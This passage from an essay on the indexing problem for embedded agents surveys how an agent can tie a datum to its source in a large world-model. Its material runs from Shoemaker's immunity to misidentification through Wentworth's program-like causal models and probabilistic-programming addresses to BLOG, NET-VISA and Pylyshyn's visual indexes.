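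A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory covers the physical world, the results of computations, and how the two depend on each other. The agent can then ask which computations the world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if the program could not have given a different output without the world's physical state being different. Suppose a program outputs "on" when the temperature is 7 degrees, and this output closes a relay in the greenhouse. If the output had been "off", the relay would have been open, so the greenhouse runs the program. A stone on the floor would have been the same either way, so it doesn't run the program.

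An agent can use this test to look for worlds that run its own program on the inputs it has received, so nobody has to tell it which object is its sensor. But it has to know its own program, and its designers have to build in the rule for what counts as running a program. The theory also has an odd consequence, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. The agent can never value a world less because a computation is running there, so it couldn't object to a simulation of somebody suffering just because the simulation exists.

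### What a recent theory keeps fixed

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe. While AIXI predicts what it will perceive, the extended agent also predicts its own actions, so it can be uncertain about itself and learn from what it does.

Suppose two greenhouse robots run the same program, and one notices that it has decided to water the plants before dawn. It can conclude that the other will probably do the same. The theory supports this inference because it gives simpler universes a higher prior probability, and a universe where two robots share a program usually takes fewer bits to describe than one where their programs differ. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world would miss the connection. The robot makes the inference by ordinary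 updating (step 3), without a special rule for connecting its own decision to the other robot.

But Meulemans and colleagues still fix where the agent's inputs go. They define a universe as a probability distribution over histories of actions and percepts (what the agent perceives). The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and come with a given code for translating them into bits, so every history has a marked place for each percept. If there are several agents, they are numbered, and the notation marks which history belongs to which agent. An agent may be uncertain about which universe it is in and even which policy it is following, but not about which part of the history is its own input.

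They also set aside the possibility that the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy. This makes sense in a theory mainly about how agents predict one another, but it means the theory assumes the weaker meaning of step 2 and doesn't explain how a physical agent could come to satisfy it. A robot with swapped plugs could learn the new pattern in its percepts, but the theory doesn't require its hypotheses to mention the plugs.

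### Whose pain it is

Philosophers have looked for data with a guaranteed index in people's knowledge of their own minds. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that somebody in an accident might see a broken arm beside him and mistake his neighbour's arm for his own. But it would make no sense to ask a man with toothache whether he is sure he is the one in pain. Sydney Shoemaker developed this idea in 1968, arguing that some judgements are *immune to error through misidentification*, which means that one can't know that somebody has a certain property and be mistaken only about who it is.

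Perry's judgement in the supermarket wasn't immune to misidentification, because he knew that somebody was spilling sugar but was wrong about who. Shoemaker claims that nobody could make this mistake about a pain they feel. They couldn't discover later that the pain was real but somebody else was feeling it.

Reports of *thought insertion*, a symptom of schizophrenia, seem to challenge this. Some patients say that certain thoughts in their minds belong to another person. In a case the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described in 1970, a woman said that a television presenter's thoughts came into her mind, which he used like a projection screen. The philosopher John Campbell argued that such patients may be right that a thought is occurring but wrong about whose it is. If so, thoughts are not immune to this kind of error.

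Other philosophers, including Annalisa Coliva, reply that the patient accepts that the thought is in her own mind, which is why she complains, but denies that she produced it. On this reading, she has indexed the thought correctly to the mind it occurs in but wrongly to its source. Whatever "my thought" means, where the thought occurs and what produced it are different questions about the same datum, as they were for the survivor's yellow print.

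With pain, the guarantee covers who is in pain but not which part of the body is responsible. A heart attack can cause pain in the left arm, and people who have lost a foot may feel pain where it used to be. If a surgeon somehow connected the nerves of a man's hand to a woman's brain, she would feel the pain when he burned his hand, as in the case of the swapped plugs. It would be her pain, as Shoemaker says, but she would be wrong to treat her own hand for the burn.

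Shoemaker thought that memory offers a weaker guarantee. He imagined *quasi-memories*, which are like memories except that they may come from someone else's experience. A person who could have them would need a further reason to believe that she was the one who stood by the creek. An agent is in this position if somebody can copy its records into another machine. It can be sure that it now has a record of the creek without being sure that it ever measured it.

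### Inference needs candidates

An agent can infer an index by ordinary updating, without any new principle of probability. Step 4 of the reduction argument is therefore true if "no separate indexing problem" means only this.

Step 3 is less helpful to an agent that can't represent every candidate. Meulemans and colleagues can guarantee that their agent's predictions will converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, but they expect practical systems to violate this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee doesn't cover the index, because two hypotheses can predict exactly the same inputs from different sources. If the survivor never leaves her hut, "northern lake" and "southern lake" may predict the same future for her, but she still wants to know which is true if she cares about the lake itself.

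There can be too many candidates to search one by one, even when each has a short description. Hutter estimates that a person's address takes only 111 bits, but there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>33</sup> addresses of that length. An agent that tried a billion of them every second could take 80 million billion years to find the right one. It has to use the structure of its model to find good candidates, as Astrometry.net does with small groups of stars.

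An embedded agent also can't keep all its raw input and go back to it whenever it has a new question. A digital recording of speech may contain 16,000 numbers per second, so two seconds of the investigator's voice would be 32,000 numbers. The client remembers only "X=2". If she later wonders whether he said "X" or "S", she can't go back to the sound. A defender of the reduction could fairly describe her memory of the report as the new input, with its own fixed variable, but she still has to connect the memory to whatever the report was about, which is the problem Wentworth started with in 2020.

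Suppose she eventually decides that X was the indoor temperature at some hour on Monday or Tuesday. If her model has a variable for each hour, she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is. If the model only has a general rule for how one hour's temperature depends on the previous hour's, she first needs a way to refer to those hours without writing them all out.

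## How to represent an index in a model too large to write out

Suppose the client's model covers only Monday and Tuesday, with three variables for each hour. Wentworth's table for a small model then needs 144 rows, most of them blank, and a row's name serves as the index.

She can't draw up the table if her model is a general rule, such as "each hour's indoor temperature is nine tenths of the previous hour's plus one tenth of the outdoor temperature." The rule fits on one line but applies to every hour the greenhouse exists. An embedded agent needs many rules like this because its model has to be smaller than its world.

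She has data for only a few hours, so leaving out the blank rows would save space. But she would still need a way to name a row she has never written down.

### Causal models written as programs

Wentworth proposes writing causal models like computer programs. A program of a few lines can carry out billions of steps by running the same lines repeatedly. Similarly, a causal model can describe a component once, as a *submodel*, and call it wherever that component occurs.

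In his notation, a model is a list of variables with a rule for each. In one example, x is 4, a variable called "linear" is 2x + 3, and the result is x² + linear, or 27. An operator called "do" copies the model with one variable changed. If x is set to 2, linear is 7 and the result is 11. If x stays at 4 but linear is set to 0, the result is 16. A model can also call copies of other models or of itself.

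Wentworth uses this notation to model a circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers. He starts with one submodel of a NAND gate, a component with two inputs and one output. Eleven calls to it make a unit that adds one pair of digits, and 32 calls to that unit make the whole adder, so one gate description represents 352 gates. Suppose a technician's probe slips while she tests this circuit, and her meter reads 0.3 volts. She wants to know which of the 352 gates the probe touched, but her model contains only the one description.

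Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* shows mathematically how a program defines a causal model. In one example, a tortoise takes one step each turn, while a hare has a one in four chance of jumping between one and seven steps. A few lines of code define two endless chains of variables, one for each animal's position over time. Icard also proves that no procedure can always decide whether one variable in such a model directly affects another. A search will eventually find an effect if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. So an agent may be able to name two variables in its model without being able to work out whether one affects the other.

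### The factorial example

Wentworth illustrates the indexing problem with a short program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The program, factorial(n), returns 1 if n is 0. Otherwise it calls itself to find factorial(n−1) and multiplies the answer by n. Each call is a block of variables in the causal model, and a run that starts at n = 5 has six blocks:

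| Block, from the top | n | Value it receives for factorial(n−1) | Value it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | makes no call | 1 |

Suppose a programmer is using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its variables. If the debugger shows that factorial(n−1) is 6, she must be looking at the second block. If it shows 1, she could be looking at the fourth or the fifth, and if she has no other clue, each has a probability of 50%. She can find out which by looking at n in the same block, but not by looking at the 1 again.

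If she doesn't know where the run started, a 6 still shows that n is 4 in that block, so the block is fifth from the bottom, but she can't tell how far it is from the top. If she knows she is in the second block, a 6 shows that the run started at 5, and a 1 would show that the run started at 2 or 3.

In Wentworth's own version, the debugger shows that factorial(n−1) is 7 in the second block. No whole number has a factorial of 7, so the program can't produce this value in any block. This doesn't matter for his purpose, because he only asks how to write down the claim that the 7 belongs there. But an agent that tried to update on this value would have to conclude that either the reading or its model was wrong.

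### Equations on data structures

The question is how to point to "the second block from the top" without writing out all the blocks. Wentworth expects the answer to look like an equation between two data structures. The left side is the world-model, in which each block contains the block it calls. The right side has a similar shape but contains only data. For the reading of 6, the right side would have a top block, a second block inside it with 6 in the place for factorial(n−1), and blanks everywhere else.

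Wentworth treats the two sides of the equation differently. A blank on the right means the agent doesn't know that value yet, and the agent uses whatever is on the right to solve for things on the left. The software library algex already does something similar with nested data structures. Wentworth thought it would be straightforward to extend it to recursive structures that a program expands only as needed.

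Nested blanks are clumsy for reaching the ten-thousandth block, so he also wanted instructions for moving around the model, such as "follow this recursive call two times". Starting from the top block, that instruction leads to the third, which returns the value that the second block receives for factorial(n−1). The 6 could therefore belong to either block. The choice makes no difference in the factorial program, but in a circuit the two values would be the voltages at opposite ends of a wire, and noise could make them differ.

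Wentworth considered finding a clean set of such instructions the main remaining task. He also wanted to represent an uncertain index, such as a call between ten and twenty levels deep, but he doesn't show how to express one in an equation. In 2024, he and Lorell still described the update algorithm for large models as an open problem. They hope that most updates will fade out quickly since, for example, a bird flying past the office is no evidence about the price of petrol.

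### Addresses

Other researchers needed names for the steps of a program so that they could do inference in *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices as they run. Each run describes one way the world could be. A common inference method changes one random choice, runs the program again and compares how well the two runs explain the data. It keeps most of the other choices as they were, so it has to identify each one when the program reaches it again.

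Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011), in *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation*, name each random choice by its position in the *execution trace*, the record of what happened in a run, and store its value in a database under that name. According to Probabilistic Effects' notes on the method, *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, when the program reaches a random choice, it computes the name and reuses the stored value if there is one of the right type. Otherwise it draws a new value and stores that.

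"My mother's father's mother" is an address of this kind. It starts from a known person and lists the steps to take from there. A family tree has more than a million places twenty generations back, but twenty words can specify any one of them. Addresses therefore suit a model that is too large to write out.

In Gen, a probabilistic programming system, a user records observations in a choice map, which Gen's *Choice Maps* describes as a map from hierarchical addresses to values. The greenhouse client could store 2 under "Monday", then "noon", then "indoor". Each run must use finitely many addresses, but Gen sets no limit on the number in advance, so a choice map is like Wentworth's table but needs no blank rows.

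### When the program takes a different path

An address is useful only if it refers to the same thing in every run the agent considers. Suppose a program models the greenhouse one day at a time. For each day, it randomly chooses whether somebody left the door open and, if so, how strong the draught was. It then chooses the lowest temperature that night.

If the door stays shut on both Monday and Tuesday, the program makes four choices, and the fourth is Tuesday's temperature. A client who numbers the choices might record "fourth choice: 2 degrees". If the inference method then tries a run in which the door was open on Monday, the draught becomes the second choice and Monday's temperature the third. The fourth is now whether somebody left the door open on Tuesday, so her record assigns the temperature reading to the wrong choice.

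The address "Tuesday, lowest temperature" doesn't depend on how many choices came before it, so it avoids this mistake. However, "Monday, draught" exists only in runs where the door was open on Monday. *C3* (Ritchie, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) removes stored values that the new run no longer reaches. This is fine for values the program drew at random, because it can draw new ones. But if the grower measured a draught on Monday, the program should keep her measurement and reject every run in which the door was shut that day, because a measurement at an address is also evidence that the address exists.

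*Automatic Alignment in Higher-Order Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2023) combines counting with landmarks. It analyses the code to find choices that occur in the same order in every run. An inference method can safely match these landmarks by counting. In the greenhouse program, they are the doors and the temperatures. For each gap between landmarks, the method keeps a short list of the other choices, here the draughts.

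Numbering objects also causes trouble when it is uncertain how many there are. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting points on a plane into an unknown number of clusters. If there are 50 numbered clusters and the program deletes number 3, it has to renumber clusters 4 to 50 and relabel all their points. Zaiser and colleagues instead give each cluster a unique name, so deleting one doesn't change the others' names.

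Unique names complicate the probabilities, because a set of three clusters could have arisen in any of six orders, and the calculation has to count them all. Mistakes here are easy to miss. Zaiser and colleagues show a case where a bug in Gen's shortcuts for updating a run silently produced a wrong answer.

### Whether the agent has to store the run

Wentworth wanted a way to refer to part of a run that the agent has neither carried out nor stored. Addresses can name such parts, but the systems that use addresses generally store at least one whole run.

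Ritchie and colleagues' test program resembles the factorial example. It models a chain of hidden states, and the function for each state first calls itself for the previous state. When one state changes, the older method makes or unwinds about 2N calls for a chain of N states. C3 resumes at the changed state and stops as soon as a call returns the same value as before, so it finishes only two calls. Its running time stayed constant as the chain grew from 10 observations to 100.

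This supports Wentworth and Lorell's hope that most updates stay local. But C3 saves time by keeping a record of every function call in the run. An embedded agent couldn't do that for a model of its world, although it could for a small part of that model.

*Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) uses a program's text, without running it, to break the program's overall probability into factors that show which variables can depend on which. The paper defines a trace as a map from every possible address to a value, with "null" for addresses that don't occur. This is Wentworth's table with all its blank rows, but it exists only in the mathematics, so nobody has to store it.

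### Descriptions

Two addresses can lead to the same thing. If a woman's parents are the children of two brothers, her mother's father's father is also her father's father's father. A program that calls the "person" submodel once for each address will represent him as two men, and if she attributes a letter to one of them, her beliefs about the other won't change.

Brian Milch and colleagues designed the language BLOG (Bayesian Logic) for models in which this can happen. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) explains that BLOG drops the common assumptions that the agent knows in advance which objects exist and that different terms refer to different objects. A BLOG model generates a possible world step by step, and whether an object exists and what properties it has can depend on objects generated earlier.

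Suppose the number of balls in an urn follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of six, and we know the urn isn't empty. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and draws again. "The first ball drawn" and "the second ball drawn" are different descriptions, but there is a 21% chance that they refer to the same ball. If each ball is equally likely to be blue or green, that probability rises to 34% when both draws are blue and falls to zero when the colours differ.

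BLOG can also represent an object's origin. In a radar model, aircraft generate blips, and each blip has a source and a time. The agent can then refer to "the source of this blip" before it knows which aircraft that is. The description still relies on something like an address, because BLOG identifies a blip by how it arose, for example as the first blip that aircraft 2 produced at time 8.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) applies a similar idea to citations, which often describe the same publication in different ways. The program assigns each citation to an unknown publication, then counts the distinct publications it has assigned, so it doesn't have to choose the number of publications in advance.

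An agent may not need to list the unknown objects. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) describes a method that uses only the names of known objects plus a few generic names. The number of generic names depends on how deeply the rules nest phrases such as "for every object", so a rule about every pair of objects needs two. This keeps the model small, but because the generic names are interchangeable, they can represent "some heater I don't know about" without helping the agent decide which heater it is.

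In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that general inference methods for these flexible languages are far less efficient than methods for more restricted ones. They speed up inference considerably with an algorithm that works on *partial worlds*, which give values to only some of the model's variables. Using a partial world is closer to what Wentworth wanted than storing a complete run.

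### Finding the source of a seismic signal

Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth used this kind of model in NET-VISA, which detects earthquakes and explosions. It analyses signals from the worldwide network of stations that monitors compliance with the treaty banning nuclear tests. The number of events is unknown, and the system has to infer which event, if any, caused each signal.

NET-VISA's model covers where events tend to happen, how long their waves take to reach each station, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often stations report noise. Suppose seismic waves travel at 8 kilometres per second, and an explosion happens at noon, 800 kilometres from one station and 1,600 from another. The signals should arrive at 100 and 200 seconds past noon. Those two arrival times also fit many other places, but each further station rules some of them out. Nobody could have assigned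 this explosion an index beforehand. NET-VISA adds an event to its account of the world, described as "the event that caused these signals", then infers the event's time, place and size.

In tests published in 2013, NET-VISA missed around 60% fewer events than the automated system then in use. It also found events that the human analysts had missed. An index by description is good enough for practical use in this task, although the model covers only one kind of event and a limited set of stations.

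### Pointing without a description

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, as Echeverri explains in *Indexing the World?*, argued that descriptions can't be the only way to refer to things. His argument resembles the one about explaining names by further names. If a person picks out a thing as "the one on the left", she also has to attach that description to something, so at some point she must refer to a thing without describing it.

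Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system picks out objects with *visual indexes*, a small number of mental pointers. An object causes a pointer to attach to it before the visual system has identified the object, much as a key press interrupts a computer before the computer has checked which key was pressed. The person can then open an *object file*, a temporary record of what she learns about that object.

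Pylyshyn and his colleagues tested this with identical shapes on a screen. A few shapes flash to mark them as targets, and then all the shapes move at random, usually for ten seconds. People can track four or five targets at once, even when a target's colour or shape changes, and they sometimes don't notice the change. They can also follow targets that seem to pass behind an object, but they do worse when the targets shrink to nothing and then expand again. So people seem to follow a target by its continuous path rather than by what it looks like.

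Echeverri accepts that people have these tracking abilities but disputes that a purely causal link can explain them. In the experiments, people follow the flashing shapes because somebody told them to, so their understanding of the instruction must influence which objects the pointers follow. Pylyshyn's theory makes this hard to explain, because it isolates the pointers from the rest of a person's thinking.

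Echeverri's other objection bears directly on the indexing problem. Suppose Pierre telephones and says, "Hi, it's me!" The sound comes from Pierre and carries information about him, but a listener who doesn't recognise his voice can't use it to form a thought about Pierre. Her world-model has a new entry for "whoever is speaking" and an old one for Pierre, and the causal link doesn't connect the two entries. Echeverri suggests that experience can teach people to make such connections automatically, but someone who knows Pierre only by his face and walk will still fail to recognise him on the telephone.

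Philosophers who write about *mental files* study how people keep information about one object together over longer periods. *Mental Filing Systems* (Clarke, 2022) gives the example of Lucy, who knows that Honey is a dog and learns that Honey hates the rain. Because both facts are in one file, she can conclude straight away that some dog hates the rain. If she had filed the first fact under "H" and the second under "Honey", she would first have to learn that H is Honey.

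On the standard theory, a file refers to an object through the ways its owner gets information about it, such as seeing it. Clarke argues that a file's basic function is to group information for use in reasoning, and that it can do this regardless of which object the information is about. If he is right, an agent can decide that two data belong together before it decides where in its world-model they belong. The astronomers at Parkes did this when they grouped their strange signals as perytons.

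### Between ten and twenty calls deep

A visual index can't express Wentworth's uncertain depth. A programmer at a paused debugger can point to "this call" without knowing how deep it is, but pointing doesn't record that the call is between ten and twenty deep. Once the program moves on, she can no longer point to the call and needs another way to refer to it.

An exact address can't express the uncertainty either, because each value in a choice map has one definite address. But the programmer can add two variables to her model. The first is a random choice of depth, from ten to twenty, and the second, "what the debugger showed", copies the value at that depth. She attaches her datum to the second variable, whose address she knows, and infers the first. The depth plays the same role as the association variable k. Zaiser and colleagues likewise make the cluster that produced each point a random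 choice.

A description can express the uncertainty directly, as in "the call where the debugger stopped, which is between ten and twenty deep". BLOG can represent this too, because it can draw an object at random from all those that meet a condition. The description has to mention the debugger to pick out the call that the datum came from, because "a call between ten and twenty deep" fits eleven calls.

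Suppose the run started at n = 25, all eleven depths are equally likely, and the debugger's window shows only the last three digits of factorial(n−1), which are 800. Only the twelfth, fourteenth and fifteenth blocks (counting the top block as the first) fit, because they receive the factorials of 13, 11 and 10. Each now has probability one third. A notation that allowed only ranges, such as "ten to twenty", couldn't represent this result exactly, so the agent needs a probability for each depth.

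There are only eleven candidates because each call to factorial makes at most one further call. In a family tree, each person has two parents, so "an ancestor between ten and twenty generations back" covers 2,096,128 places. A short program can still represent this uncertainty by choosing a number of generations, then tossing a coin at each step to decide between mother and father.

Finding the right ancestor could take a long search unless the agent uses the structure of the tree. Suppose a woman finds a letter from a male ancestor in that range who had her surname. If children always take their father's surname and no unrelated family shares hers, every step to him must go through a father. This leaves eleven candidates, one in each generation, and she can work that out without listing the other two million places.
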